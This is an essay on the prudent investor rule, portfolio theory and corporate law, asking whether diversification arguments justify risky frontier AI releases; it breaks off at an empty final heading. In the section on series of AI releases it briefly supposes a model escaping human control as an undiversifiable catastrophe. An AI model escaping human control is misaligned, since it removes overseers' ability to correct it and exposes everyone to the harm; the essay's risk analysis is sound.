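# The Prudent Investor Rule and Undiversifiable Catastrophic Risk

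## The prudent investor rule and how it judges a risk

American courts use the prudent investor rule to judge how a trustee has invested other people's money. Under the rule, no type of investment is too risky in itself. A court looks at how the investment affected the risk and expected return of the trust's whole portfolio. Shares in an untried company would be reckless as a trust's only holding but can be a sensible small part of a large mixed portfolio. Every US state has enacted the rule, and federal law applies a version of it to most private pension funds. It governs many trillions of dollars, according to *The Prudent Investor Rule and Market Risk* (Schanzenbach and Sitkoff, 2017).

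The same reasoning might apply to other risks that people take on behalf of others. Frontier AI deployment, meaning the release or large-scale use of the most capable AI models of the day, offers large expected benefits and carries some risk of very large harm. A risky release might be prudent as one of a society's many ventures, in the way that a risky holding can be prudent inside a diversified portfolio. Trust law does not settle this, because the rule binds trustees of property. A company does not become a trustee for the public by releasing a model, even if a trust holds power over the company. Applying the rule to AI is therefore an argument by analogy, and its strength depends on whether the reasons behind the rule also hold for AI.

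### Trustees and the duty of prudence

In a trust, one person (the settlor) transfers property to another (the trustee) to hold and manage for the benefit of others (the beneficiaries). Often one beneficiary follows another, as when a widow receives the income for life and the children receive what remains at her death. The trustee has most of an owner's powers but not the right to enjoy the property. Lawyers call a person in that position a fiduciary.

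Beneficiaries bear the consequences of the trustee's choices, and trust law protects them mainly through two duties. The duty of loyalty requires the trustee to act solely in the beneficiaries' interest. The duty of prudence requires the trustee to manage the property with reasonable care, skill and caution. Courts judge prudence objectively, by comparing the trustee with a prudent trustee in a similar position, so a bank must meet the standard of a prudent professional and a family member that of a prudent amateur.

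### From approved lists to the whole portfolio

For most of its history, the law judged the prudence of each investment separately. In 1720 the South Sea Bubble, a speculative boom in the shares of an English trading company, collapsed. England's Court of Chancery, which supervised trusts, afterwards drew up a list of investments it would presume proper for a trustee. Legislatures in England and the United States later enacted such lists. These legal lists favoured government bonds and first mortgages and tended to exclude shares.

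Massachusetts took a different approach in 1830, in *Harvard College & Massachusetts General Hospital v. Amory*. A testator had left $50,000 in trust for his wife, with the remainder to go to the college and the hospital. The trustees held manufacturing and insurance shares, which paid the widow well, but the two institutions complained that these investments put the capital at risk. The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court held that the trustees had not abused the trust. Justice Putnam wrote that a trustee should observe "how men of prudence, discretion and intelligence manage their own affairs", considering both the probable income and the probable safety of the capital. This standard became the prudent man rule.

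The prudent man rule was a flexible standard that later courts made rigid. *Does the Prudent Investor Need the Uniform Prudent Investor Act* (Begleiter, 1999) traces this change from *King v. Talbot* (1869), in which New York's highest court read the rule as excluding all speculation and rejected common stocks. Most states adopted legal lists of permitted investments between 1850 and the early 1900s. Many returned to some version of the prudent man rule from the late 1930s on, at a time when studies showed trusts in prudent-man states earning almost double the returns of trusts in list states. But judges treated each decided case as a precedent for the next, and whole categories of investment became improper whatever else the trust held. Courts ruled out venture capital, buying securities on margin and buying land for resale, and they usually treated options, futures and second mortgages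 as speculative too.

Suppose a trust of $1 million holds twenty stocks worth $50,000 each. Over a year, one company fails and its shares become worthless, while the other nineteen rise by 10 percent, leaving the trust with $1,045,000. A court that looked at the failed company alone could still hold the trustee liable for the $50,000. This approach therefore discouraged diversification, as Schanzenbach and Sitkoff point out, because each additional risky holding could lead to another lawsuit.

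Looking at one investment at a time also made it easy for courts to judge by results. In the 1931 New Jersey case *In re Chamberlain's Estate*, the testator died in August 1929 and the executors kept his stocks through the crash. The court reasoned that everyone had known a crash was "almost sure to occur" and that the executors should have sold at once.

Economists had meanwhile developed another way to think about risk, modern portfolio theory, which Harry Markowitz formalized in 1952. In this theory, an investment's risk is the uncertainty of its return, measured by variance, and investors choose among whole portfolios. From the 1970s legal scholars argued that trust law should adopt it. In 1990 the American Law Institute, a private body of lawyers, judges and scholars that publishes influential summaries of the law called Restatements, approved a new prudent investor rule, which it published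 in 1992 in the Restatement (Third) of Trusts. Richard Revesz, then the institute's director, wrote in The ALI Adviser (2017) that this was an unusual step because the rule contradicted the case law and lacked even a minority line of cases to support it. In 1994 the Uniform Law Commission, which drafts model statutes for the states, turned the rule into the Uniform Prudent Investor Act. By 2006 every state had enacted the Act or something similar.

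### What the Act asks of a trustee

The Act is short, and its drafters explained it in official comments. The Maine Legislature's *An Act to Reform the Standard of Fiduciary Prudence* (1995), a bill to adopt the Act in Maine, includes the Act's text and the comments.

As a first step, section 2 requires a court to evaluate a decision about any one asset in the context of the entire trust portfolio and as part of an overall strategy. According to the comments, an investment that would be imprudent alone can be prudent when it is sensibly related to the trust's other assets, or to assets outside the trust. No kind of property is improper in itself. The drafters give the example of the long-term bond, which lawyers once thought ideal for trusts but which turned out to carry a serious risk from inflation. State legislatures have kept this wording. The Utah Legislature's *Standard of care* (2025),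 in force since May 2025, repeats the sentence about the whole portfolio.

Section 2 also requires a level of risk reasonably suited to the trust. The comments contrast a trust that supports an elderly widow of modest means with one that accumulates money for a young heir to great wealth. The widow's trust can tolerate much less risk, even if both trustees can buy the same securities. The trustee has to consider, among other things, the beneficiaries' other resources, the trust's need for cash and regular income, and any need to preserve capital. So the portfolio test does not make a risk acceptable on its own, because the trustee must first work out how much loss these beneficiaries could stand.

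The trustee must also diversify. Section 3 makes an exception when, because of special circumstances, the trust's purposes are better served without diversifying. Examples in the comments include a business that the family wants to keep and a block of shares that would bring a heavy tax bill if sold. The settlor can also relax the duty in the trust document, as with almost every other rule in the Act.

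A trustee who takes over a trust must review its assets within a reasonable time and make any changes needed to comply with the rule. The duty continues after that. Under the comments, "managing" includes monitoring, which covers existing investments as well as new ones. In *Tibble v. Edison International* (2015), a dispute over a company retirement plan, the US Supreme Court held that a trustee has a continuing duty to monitor investments and remove imprudent ones, separate from the duty to choose well at the start.

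Under Section 8, a court decides whether the trustee complied by looking at the facts and circumstances at the time of the decision, not with hindsight. "Trustees are not insurers," the drafters wrote, and a loss does not by itself prove a breach.

### Why diversification works, and for which risks

In the comments, the drafters justify the duty to diversify by arguing that stocks do not all rise and fall together. The gains in one investment will therefore "cancel out the losses" in another, according to a passage they take from the legal scholar Jonathan Macey. Their example is the Arab oil embargo of 1973, when international oil companies' shares fell while domestic oil producers and coal companies benefited. An investor who owned only international oil stocks took the full loss, while one with a broad enough portfolio could offset some of it.

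Diversification cancels only some risk, and only when holdings respond differently to the same event. The comments quote a finance textbook, which notes that a diversified portfolio is less risky than its separate holdings are on average "as long as stock prices do not move exactly together". The drafters were writing about securities markets, where this condition nearly always holds to some degree, so they had little reason to ask about cases where it does not.

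The comments divide risk into two kinds. Uncompensated risk is risk that an investor can remove by adding different stocks or bonds. Anyone can do this at little cost, so the market offers no reward for keeping the risk, and "nobody pays the investor for owning too few stocks." Compensated risk carries a higher expected return. The comments give the example of a start-up technology firm, whose investors demand a higher expected return than investors in a mature company in a settled industry.

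The start-up is a slightly loose example because much of the risk in any one start-up is particular to it (the product fails, the founder leaves), and an investor can spread that risk over many start-ups. Schanzenbach and Sitkoff define the terms more exactly. In their account, compensated risk is market risk, which comes with taking part in the market, and uncompensated risk is idiosyncratic risk, which belongs to a particular investment. On that reading, the extra return on the start-up compensates only for the part of its risk that would remain in a diversified portfolio.

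A risk is "compensated" if investors can expect a higher return for bearing it, whatever the size of the risk. Investors who earn a higher return for holding stocks still lose money in a crash. A trustee can therefore defend a risky holding by arguing either that the rest of the portfolio will absorb the loss, or that the loss would hurt but the expected gain is worth it. The Act accepts both arguments in appropriate circumstances, but the reasoning that gains cancel losses supports only the first.

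The law is also much firmer about diversifiable risk than about nondiversifiable risk. *Uncompensated risk*, a 2017 article by two fiduciary consultants in The Tax Adviser, quotes the Restatement on both. A trustee who fails to diversify on a reasonable basis ordinarily violates the duties of caution, care and skill. For nondiversifiable risk, the Restatement describes the trustee's duties and objectives as "not as distinct".

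Instead of a distinct duty, the rule relies on a judgment about suitability. The Restatement states that no degree of risk can be called prudent or imprudent in general. It tells the trustee to consider the trust's tolerance for volatility, and warns in particular about having to raise large amounts of cash for the beneficiaries in a falling market. It also treats undue caution as a failing, since beneficiaries lose when a trustee passes up good returns. These instructions are sensible for deciding how much of a family's money to put into stocks, but they do not set a limit on undiversifiable risk, and the language about volatility does not settle whether the rule itself forbids a ruinous bet.

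If other ventures can offset the danger of releasing an AI model, the clearest part of the prudent investor rule, on diversification, lends the release some support by analogy. If the danger would also hit those other ventures, the analogy has to rest on the vaguer part of the rule, which requires a trustee to decide how much risk the beneficiaries can bear and to defend that decision. A developer could still argue that the expected benefits justify the release, but diversification would not support that argument.

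### A trust full of IBM shares

A New York case illustrates the firm part of the law. Frances Rowe died in April 1989, and her will created a trust with Wilber National Bank as trustee. The trust's only asset was 30,000 shares of IBM. For fifteen years, the bank had to pay charities $270,300 a year, which was 8 percent of the trust's initial value for estate tax purposes, and then give whatever remained to Rowe's nieces. FindLaw publishes the appeal court's August 2000 opinion as *In re the Estate of Frances E. Rowe*.

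The shares stood at about $117 when the trust began in September 1989. Annual dividends were less than $5 a share, or under $150,000 in total, so the bank had to find at least another $120,000 a year elsewhere. In October 1989 the bank's trust committee noticed that the price had slipped and decided to wait for it to recover before diversifying. The bank sold some call options for income, and in February 1991 it sold 7,959 shares at $125 and $136. At the end of 1994 it still held 19,398 shares, then worth $74 each. The trust's value had fallen 47 percent, from $3,521,250 to $1,853,937, partly because of payments to the charities.

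The nieces objected, and the trial court found that the bank should have sold most of the IBM stock by January 1990. It removed the bank as trustee, ordered it to refund its commissions and awarded $630,249 in damages and interest. The bank argued on appeal that this was only a paper loss and that the trust had ten years left, but the appeal court upheld the award. The shares were easy to sell, so the loss was easy to measure, and the judges saw no sense in keeping a negligent trustee just because the trust's term had not ended.

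The fall in IBM's price prompted the case, but the faults the courts listed were visible at the time. The bank did not follow its own manual, which called for diversified accounts. It used the same target prices for IBM across the whole department, without adjusting for this trust's unusually heavy payments. The nieces' expert called the plan to wait for a better price "wishful hoping". Neither tax problems nor the terms of the will prevented a sale.

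The opinion applied New York's older prudent person rule, because the state's Prudent Investor Act covers only investments that a trustee made or held from January 1, 1995. New York judges were already considering each decision in relation to the entire portfolio by then, so the older rule raised much the same questions, though it was still the looser test. In *In the Matter of the James M. McDonald III Trust* (2026), a dispute about J.C. Penney shares that a bank had sold gradually between 1973 and 1983, the New York Appellate Division called the newer standard "more exacting". Even under the older rule, the court refused to dismiss the beneficiary's complaint. The bank had reduced the holding by 93 percent, but its records did not show that anyone had regularly reconsidered the plan for this trust.

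### What trustees did after the reform

Rowe's trust carried too much diversifiable risk, but the reform's measured effect on trusts generally was to add market risk. Schanzenbach and Sitkoff used annual reports that banks file with federal regulators, which show how much trust property each bank manages and, from 1986 to 2008, how much of it was in stocks. Because states adopted the rule in different years, the researchers could compare banks before and after a change in their state's law. On average, adoption raised the share of trust assets in stocks by 3.34 percentage points.

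The increase was uneven in a way that fits the rule. The study used a bank's average trust size as a rough measure of how much risk its trusts could bear, since a large trust can keep up its payments through a bad year and its beneficiaries probably have other money. Banks in the bottom quarter by average trust size showed no consistent change. Those between the 25th and 90th percentiles raised their stockholdings by about 4 to 5 points in most versions of the analysis. The effect grew over several years, which would make sense if trustees needed time to rearrange old portfolios. Results for the largest trusts varied with the method. Average trust size is a crude measure of what any one beneficiary can afford to lose, but the pattern is hard to explain if trustees were buying stocks indiscriminately.

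The two authors also looked for signs that trustees managed the extra risk. A trustee with a target of half stocks and half bonds has to sell some stock after prices rise to return to it, so the trust's stockholdings will grow by less than the market does over the full year. After the reform, year-end stockholdings tracked January-to-September returns on the S&P 500 index more closely than before, but not full-year returns. The authors take this as evidence that trustees were rebalancing during the year. There was little sign that trustees bought stock when the market fell, perhaps because they needed the cash to pay beneficiaries.

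The study could not test whether diversification improved, because the reports give totals for each bank rather than for single trusts, and a bank's combined holdings could resemble the whole market even if each of its trusts owned only a few stocks. It also does not judge whether the new level of stockholding was right, because experts disagree about how much market risk suits a given tolerance for loss. After the financial crisis of 2008, some scholars argued that the rule led trustees to hold far too much stock, and wanted a return to safe harbours or approved lists. The findings weaken the charge that trustees ignored risk, but they do not settle whether trustees took too much of it, a question the Restatement also leaves to judgment.

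Stocks made up about 50 percent of the trust assets in these reports from 1986 to 1994 and about 67 percent from 1995 to 2000. Earlier work by the same researchers attributes at most a third of the rise directly to the new statutes. In 2008 the value of the trusts fell by almost 25 percent. A trustee who had followed every step of the Act and held hundreds of different stocks would have shared in that loss, because nearly all stocks fell at once.

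## What diversification removes and what it leaves

Portfolio theory has a short formula for how much risk diversification removes and how much it leaves.

### The variance of a pool

Economists usually measure an investment's risk by the standard deviation of its return, which is roughly the typical gap between the return investors expect and the one they get. The variance is the square of the standard deviation. The correlation between two returns is a number from −1 to 1 that measures how they move together. A correlation of 1 means they move in exact step, 0 means they show no tendency to move together, and a negative number means one tends to rise when the other falls.

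Suppose an investor divides a sum equally among N holdings. Each holding has standard deviation s, and each pair has correlation r. The portfolio's return is the average of the N separate returns. To find its variance, pair every holding with every holding, itself included, add up one term for each pairing and divide by N². Each of the N pairings of a holding with itself adds s². Each of the N(N − 1) pairings of two different holdings adds r·s². So

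variance = [N·s² + N(N − 1)·r·s²] / N² = s²/N + (1 − 1/N)·r·s²

As N grows, s²/N shrinks towards zero, while the rest of the expression approaches r·s². A portfolio of 100 holdings has 100 pairings of a holding with itself and 9,900 pairings of different holdings, so its risk depends far more on how the holdings move together than on how risky any one of them is.

If s = 30 percent and the returns are uncorrelated, the portfolio's standard deviation falls to 9.5 percent with 10 holdings and 3 percent with 100, and it keeps falling as the investor adds more. With the same s and r = 0.3, it falls only to 18.2 percent with 10 holdings and 16.6 percent with 100, and never below 16.4 percent. Most of the available benefit therefore comes from the first few holdings. The official comments in the Maine Legislature's bill make the same point, quoting the Restatement's view that a small number of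 well-chosen securities from different industries already brings significant advantages.

Markowitz's *Portfolio Selection* (1952) gave the general version of the formula, in which holdings can differ in size, risk and correlation. Markowitz also argued against an older rule that investors should spread their money among the securities with the highest expected return. That rule relied on the law of large numbers, by which the average of many independent results settles close to its expected value. He replied that the returns from securities are "too intercorrelated" for the law to apply, and that diversification "cannot eliminate all variance."

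The article also warned against judging diversification by the number of securities. A portfolio of sixty railway securities is less diversified than the same sum spread across railways, utilities, mines and various manufacturers, because firms in one industry tend to do badly at the same time. In a hypothetical example with s at 30 percent throughout, sixty railway stocks with a correlation of 0.6 leave a standard deviation of 23.4 percent, while ten stocks from different industries with a correlation of 0.2 leave 15.9 percent.

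### Why investors earn a premium for the rest

Markowitz described how an investor should choose a portfolio but left open how the market compensates risk. Sharpe (1964), in *Capital Asset Prices*, worked out what prices would result if all investors chose this way. Trust law bases its distinction between compensated and uncompensated risk on Sharpe's result.

Two companies can have equally volatile shares for different reasons. One drills for oil, and its fortunes depend on whether it finds any. The other makes cars, and its profits rise and fall with the economy. A dry well barely affects an investor who has put 1 percent of a broad portfolio into the driller. If the driller's shares sold at a discount because of their volatility, diversified investors would buy them until the discount disappeared. The carmaker does worst in the years when most of the portfolio is also down, and adding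 more stocks does not remove that risk. Someone has to own the carmaker's shares, so their price must be low enough, and their expected return high enough, to persuade investors to hold them.

Sharpe called the part of a security's risk that moves with a fully diversified portfolio its systematic risk, and suggested that it arises because securities share a dependence on the level of economic activity. Expected return rises in a straight line with systematic risk alone. If a riskless loan earns 4 percent and the market is expected to earn 9 percent, a stock that moves one for one with the market should also earn 9 percent, and one that moves twice as much should earn 14 percent. A stock with no link to the market should earn 4 percent, however much its price varies.

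The model assumes that all investors agree about the prospects of every security and can all borrow and lend at the same rate. Sharpe called these assumptions "highly restrictive and undoubtedly unrealistic" but defended the theory on the basis of its implications. In his 1990 Nobel lecture, *Capital Asset Prices with and without Negative Holdings*, he still considered the model's main conclusion to be that expected returns depend on market risk, not total risk.

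An investor who dislikes market risk can also hold less of it. In Sharpe's model, moving half of a portfolio into a riskless asset halves both its standard deviation and its premium, so the 16.4 percent standard deviation that adding stocks could not remove falls to 8.2 percent. The trustee for the elderly widow can cut risk in this way.

### A loss that multiplies every holding

Neither remedy works against a common-factor loss, which multiplies the value of every holding by the same fraction. Let X₁ to X_N be what each holding would be worth at the end of the year for every dollar put into it, and let w₁ to w_N be the shares of the portfolio in each. Then final wealth per dollar invested is

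W = K × (w₁X₁ + w₂X₂ + … + w_N X_N)

In an ordinary year K equals 1 and has no effect. With probability p, K equals zero, and W is then zero whatever the sum in the brackets. The investor's choice of weights and number of holdings changes only that sum. The chance of losing everything is therefore at least p for every possible portfolio, and exactly p if the holdings never all fail when K equals 1.

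Suppose p, the chance of a catastrophe that makes every holding worthless, is 1 percent, and each holding also has an independent 20 percent chance of becoming worthless on its own. An investor with one holding has a 20.8 percent chance of losing everything. With two holdings the chance falls to about 5 percent, with five to 1.03 percent, and with ten to almost exactly 1 percent. Adding more holdings cannot lower it below 1 percent, because diversification does not reduce p.

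Variance is a poor guide to a risk like this. Suppose that in a year without catastrophe the holdings are independent, and each ends up worth $1 on average with a standard deviation of 30 cents. With a 1 percent chance that K is zero, the correlation between any two holdings is only 0.1, and the standard deviation of a very large portfolio is about 10 percent. By that measure it looks safer than the stock portfolio with r = 0.3, whose standard deviation stays above 16.4 percent. Yet it has a 1 in 100 chance of ending the year worth nothing, while the stock portfolio has good and bad years. Mean-variance theory uses only the expected return and the spread around it, so it misses this difference. Sharpe acknowledged in 1964 that the approach can mislead, and noted that Markowitz would have preferred a measure of downside deviations alone.

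Moving from stocks to cash or government bonds does not help either, because K multiplies the value of every asset. Extinction is the clearest case, and the Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture by the minister Andrew Leigh, builds it into the formula economists use for a society's welfare over time. Leigh multiplies each year's welfare by a survival term, which is 1 while humanity exists and 0 afterward. The term stays at 1 in a depression or a war, when consumption falls and later recovers. Extinction leaves no sector or country whose gains could offset the loss.

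A catastrophe from AI need not be of this kind. An AI model that helps criminals defraud people in one country leaves other countries and most other activities intact. K could also fall to 0.6 rather than to zero, in which case every portfolio would lose 40 percent but none would be wiped out. The common-factor model applies to an AI release only to the extent that the release's worst outcomes would affect everything at once, and the likelihood of such outcomes has to be estimated from evidence. The common-factor model also does not prove that a developer should never accept a nonzero p, since large enough gains in the other cases might justify it.

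### Insurance that cannot pay

People usually pay someone else to bear a loss they cannot diversify away. That works when the other party is not exposed to the same loss. A contract that promises a payment if K is zero adds another term inside the brackets, but K multiplies that term too, so the contract pays nothing.

*End-of-the-World Trade*, a 2008 London Review of Books essay on the credit crisis, describes a real market in such contracts. Banks and hedge funds bought insurance that would pay out only if about a third of Europe's leading investment-grade companies, or half of North America's, defaulted. One banker, asked what could cause that, could think only of a revolutionary Marxist government in Washington. Cover of $10 million normally cost $2,000 to $3,000 a year. By November 2007 it cost ten times as much and was hard to buy in quantity "from anyone you trusted."

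The buyers of this insurance did not expect to collect, because if half of America's top companies went bankrupt, the insurer would almost certainly have failed long before. They bought the contracts because the price moved daily with the credit market, which offset swings in their other positions and let traders book their profits. The contracts worked as a hedge against fear of a collapse, but they would have been almost useless in an actual one. An investor worried about AI might do something similar by betting on falling share prices and closing the bet at the first serious warning. That would protect against a bad scare, but only if there is a warning and a working market in which to collect.

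AI shares could be a partial hedge against AI. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen 2026) models a household that can buy shares in listed AI companies but not the private stakes of founders and early investors. In the model's baseline, a sudden leap in AI productivity raises total consumption by half but halves the household's share of it, so the household's consumption falls by a quarter. Because dividends on AI shares more than triple just as the household becomes poorer, it will pay extra for the shares in advance. But some leaps end in extinction, and a higher probability of extinction reduces the premium on AI shares because dividends would have no value afterward.

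Chen, an economist at the US Federal Reserve Board, wrote the preface and had AI agents write the rest. The preface says that a different proposition, about blocking AI development, is wrong as stated, but the result about extinction does not depend on that proposition. It follows from one step in the pricing formula, which counts the hedge only in cases where people survive. AI shares may well be worth having for a household worried about its wages, but they offer no protection if K is zero.

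### Adding bets and dividing a stake

Another defence of risk-taking is that someone who takes many good bets will come out ahead in the end, as an insurance company does. The economist Paul Samuelson examined this idea in *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963) through a bet he offered colleagues at lunch. Each could call a coin toss, winning $200 if right and losing $100 if wrong. One colleague refused because losing $100 would hurt more than winning $200 would please, but offered to take 100 such bets in a row.

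The colleague had a point about the odds, because a bettor needs only 34 wins in 100 to come out ahead, and the chance of falling short is about 1 in 2,300. But the most the bettor can lose rises from $100 to $10,000. Samuelson objected that the colleague had added risks together when the sensible thing was to divide one risk into pieces. A hundred bets of $2 against $1 would have had the same chance of a profit, and the most the bettor could lose would still have been $100.

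| Offer | Expected gain | Standard deviation | Worst loss | Chance of a loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One bet: win $200 or lose $100 | $50 | $150 | $100 | 1 in 2 |
| 100 bets: win $200 or lose $100 each | $5,000 | $1,500 | $10,000 | about 1 in 2,300 |
| 100 bets: win $2 or lose $1 each | $50 | $15 | $100 | about 1 in 2,300 |

The formula for a pool of N holdings describes the bottom row, where one stake is divided into N parts, so each extra holding lowers the total risk. In the middle row, every extra bet adds a full stake, and the total risk in dollars rises, though more slowly than the expected gain. Likewise, an insurer that doubles the number of ships it covers also doubles its greatest possible loss. It makes its owners safer when it also doubles the number of owners, so that each has a smaller share in more ships.

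Samuelson also proved a theorem about the colleague's answer. Suppose a person would refuse the single bet at every level of wealth that the 100 tosses could lead to. This person would want to refuse the last toss whatever the earlier results, so 100 tosses are no better than 99. The same reasoning removes the ninety-ninth toss, and so on back to the first. If this person judges by expected utility, the probability-weighted average of how good each outcome would be, they should therefore refuse the whole series.

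Samuelson's result assumes that a person would refuse the single bet at every level of wealth. He warned in a footnote that a long series might be worth taking if the single bet became acceptable at higher wealth and the penalty for losses at lower wealth was not infinite. Ross (1999), in *Adding Risks*, argued that accepting long sequences of good bets is consistent with expected utility theory and quite common. Whelan (2024), in *Samuelson's Fallacy of Large Numbers With Decreasing Absolute Risk Aversion*, reached a conclusion closer to Samuelson's. Whelan assumed that people become more willing to risk a given sum as they grow richer, a standard assumption in economics. For one common form of such preferences, a person needs wealth of at least $401 to accept Samuelson's bet once and $1,103 to accept eleven of them.

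Eleven straight losses would cost $1,100, so the second threshold is just above the wealth that the worst run would wipe out. In Whelan's examples, wealth near zero is almost infinitely bad, so nobody accepts even a tiny chance of it for any gain. Ross's conditions, as Whelan describes them, limit how bad losing can be but not how good winning can be. Much of the disagreement is about the worst outcome, which is easy to overlook in the coin-toss story because losing $10,000 would not ruin most professors. Repetition does not reduce the total stake, and even on Ross's side of the argument, the reason to take the long series is its growing expected gain.

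### A series of AI releases

A developer that releases one frontier model after another could be in either position, depending on the harm. Many ordinary harms are split into small losses across many people. If a model gives bad tax advice to some users, each error costs one household a limited sum, and the benefits to millions of others can outweigh it. Releasing first to 1 percent of users puts roughly 1 percent of those households at risk, which is close to Samuelson's $2 bet.

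The worst harms cannot be divided in this way. If a model could help someone build a pathogen that spreads worldwide, or could itself escape human control, each release exposes the whole world to that chance, so a series of releases adds bets rather than dividing one stake among them. Limiting a release does not necessarily shrink the stake, since a single user in the first 1 percent might be enough to cause the harm. Samuelson's tosses were independent, but successive models share training methods and data, so a flaw that testers missed in one may be present in the next.

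A developer can study what happened after each release, fix faults and cancel the next one. Samuelson's bettor had to agree to all 100 tosses in advance and could not stop or learn anything on the way. This difference is the best argument for releasing in small steps, but it depends on early releases giving some sign of the danger while there is still time to act. The theorem shows only that if no single release would be worth its risk at any stage of the series, making the series longer cannot make the releases worth it together.

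### What netting assumes

The argument that gains in some holdings will make up for losses in others has four conditions built into it:

- The losses do not all coincide. In the formula r must be less than 1, and the closer it is to 1 the less the pool removes.
- No loss swamps the pool. A trust with twenty equal shareholdings can lose one of them completely and be only 5 percent poorer. A business with unlimited liability could cost it many times what it paid, and the other nineteen might not cover the bill.
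- The holder survives to collect the gains. Samuelson remarked that even a casino, with the odds in its favour on every game, cannot be sure that a run of bad luck will not break it.
- The holder can change positions. A trustee can sell a bad investment or move money into bonds, and the duty to monitor would mean little otherwise.

Market risk strains only the first of these conditions for a well-run trust. After the 2008 crash, American bank-managed trusts still held about three-quarters of their money. Their trustees were still operating and could sell shares or keep them, and those who kept them could hope to earn the premium in later years. A trustee can reasonably accept such a risk for beneficiaries who can bear a bad year.

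A total common-factor loss violates all four conditions. Every holding loses all its value at the same time, the loss equals the whole pool, and no holder or market remains. The premium that makes market risk worth bearing is an average over good and bad years, and an investor earns it only by surviving to the good ones.

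## Whose portfolio counts

The prudent investor rule applies to the portfolio of a single trust, and the trustee serves only that trust's beneficiaries. A loss to anyone else counts only if it also causes a loss to the trust, for example through a lawsuit.

### One company in several accounts

Suppose a trust of $1 million puts $10,000 into the shares of a company that develops frontier AI models. Shareholders have limited liability, so the trust can lose no more than its $10,000. If a rival overtakes the company and it goes bankrupt, the trust is 1 percent poorer, and an ordinary good year for its other holdings will cover that. If criminals use the company's model to steal $50 billion from people in other countries, and the lawsuits bankrupt the company, the trust is again 1 percent poorer. The victims lose whatever part of the $50 billion they can't recover.

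A founder with 95 percent of a fortune in the same shares loses that 95 percent in either case. The trust can therefore diversify away the risk that the company fails, but the founder cannot. The victims of the theft never chose to take any risk on the company.

A worldwide catastrophe would also hit the trust, as a common-factor loss, but refusing the shares would not protect the beneficiaries. They face the danger whether or not the trust owns the stock, and buying $10,000 of it from another investor has almost no effect on what the company does. A trustee who compares the portfolio with and without the shares will find the same chance of catastrophe but a higher expected return with them. Every small investor can correctly reason this way about their own portfolio, but together they provide the money to build the models.

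### Why courts let directors take risks

The diversification argument also appears in corporate law. Under the business judgment rule, American courts do not hold directors liable for an honest, reasonably informed decision that turns out badly. In *Joy v. North* (1982), a shareholder sued over a Connecticut bank's losses on loans to a property developer, and the federal appeals court in New York explained the rule partly by noting that shareholders can diversify.

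Judge Ralph Winter's opinion compared two investments. The first has a 40 percent chance of gaining 15, a 40 percent chance of gaining 1 and a 20 percent chance of losing 13, so its expected gain is 3.8. The second gains 6, 2 or 1 with the same probabilities, for an expected gain of 3.4. A shareholder with everything in one company might prefer the second because it never loses, but a shareholder with stakes in 200 companies should want all of them to choose the first. If the results are independent, the standard deviation of the average gain per company is about 0.7, compared with 10.5 for a single company, so the diversified shareholder ends up with close to 3.8 per company. If courts punished directors each time the first investment lost 13, they would push every company towards the second and make diversified shareholders poorer.

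The legal scholar Peter Letsou's *Implications of Shareholder Diversification on Corporate Law and Organization* (2001) explains the business judgment rule by the interests of diversified shareholders, who want directors to choose the projects with the highest expected value. People with most of their wealth in one company may want more caution. Courts that defer to directors favour the diversified shareholders, which is fairly easy to justify because the others can diversify cheaply by buying into a mutual fund.

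Winter also wrote that the rule "extends only as far as the reasons which justify its existence", and his court allowed the suit against the bank's managers to continue. One of those reasons is that shareholders can diversify, so the case for deference is weaker when a company's failure would damage their other holdings.

### A bank that can sink the rest of the portfolio

Armour and Gordon (2014), in *Systemic Harms and Shareholder Value*, argued that shareholders in systemically important banks cannot diversify away the risk that their own banks' risk-taking adds to the market. When a large bank fails, it can bring down other banks and cut off credit to ordinary businesses, which harms much of the economy. The usual theory, by contrast, takes market risk as given and assumes that no single company affects it.

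Suppose a bank can take a gamble with a 95 percent chance of raising its share price by 20 percent and a 5 percent chance of making its shares worthless and cutting the price of all other shares by 10 percent. An investor with $100,000 in the bank alone expects to gain $14,000. An investor with $1,000 in the bank and $99,000 in other companies expects to gain $140 on the bank and lose $495 on the rest. The bank's share price reflects only the bank's own prospects, so it would rise on news of the gamble. Managers whose pay depends on the share price would take the gamble, against the wishes of most of their shareholders.

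Armour and Gordon cite studies of the 2008 crisis in which the banks whose managers had the strongest incentives to raise the share price took the greatest risks and suffered the greatest losses. Banks that were already more willing to take risks may have chosen to tie pay to the share price, but the studies are still evidence against the idea that doing so would have kept banks safe. Armour and Gordon are much less sure of the remedy than of the problem, but they propose that directors and officers should be liable to the bank itself when their misconduct contributes to a large loss. A suit could then follow heavy losses while the bank is still solvent, before a government has to rescue it.

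### The Delaware ruling on diversified shareholders

James McRitchie, a Meta shareholder, tried to turn this reasoning into law. Institutional investors owned 75 percent of Meta's publicly traded shares, and many of them have a legal duty to diversify. Mark Zuckerberg controlled the company with 13.6 percent of its equity, worth about $67.6 billion. McRitchie argued that Zuckerberg gained from anything that raised Meta's profits, even if it harmed the wider economy, while diversified shareholders bore the damage through their other holdings. On this view, Meta's directors owed duties to shareholders as diversified investors, and so had to consider how their decisions affected the whole economy. McRitchie suggested that courts could start by applying this duty to systemically significant companies.

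The Delaware Court of Chancery, which hears many of the most important American corporate cases, dismissed the suit in *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (Laster, 2024). It held that directors owe their duties to shareholders as investors in the particular company those directors serve. Delaware's Supreme Court had long assumed this, and the Court of Chancery, as a lower court, could not change it. American courts have taken this view since they first treated directors as fiduciaries in the early nineteenth century.

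Laster also doubted that the change would be wise. Meta expects its directors to own at least $750,000 of its stock, so almost any decision with side effects would expose them to a charge of conflict of interest. Judges would then have to decide whether the directors had proved that a product feature did not harm the economy as a whole. Laster treated McRitchie's complaint as one about externalities, the costs a business imposes on others without paying for them, and listed ways lawmakers can address them, such as bans, taxes and subsidies for cleaner alternatives. Companies that want a duty to diversified investors can also write one into their charters.

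The ruling settles little about the economics, because a judge can accept that diversified shareholders lose money from a company's conduct and still hold that its directors have no duty to prevent those losses. McRitchie's proposal was also narrower than it sounds. Directors would have served people who own shares in many companies, and would have considered Instagram's harm to a teenager only to the extent that it slowed economic growth.

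A duty to diversified investors could even speed up AI releases. Laster notes that companies do too little of activities with positive externalities because others get part of the benefit. If a new model makes thousands of other companies more productive, a diversified shareholder gains on all of them and may want the developer to move faster than its own profits would justify. The shareholder would want more caution only if the expected damage to the rest of the portfolio exceeded that gain.

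### A warning in a prospectus

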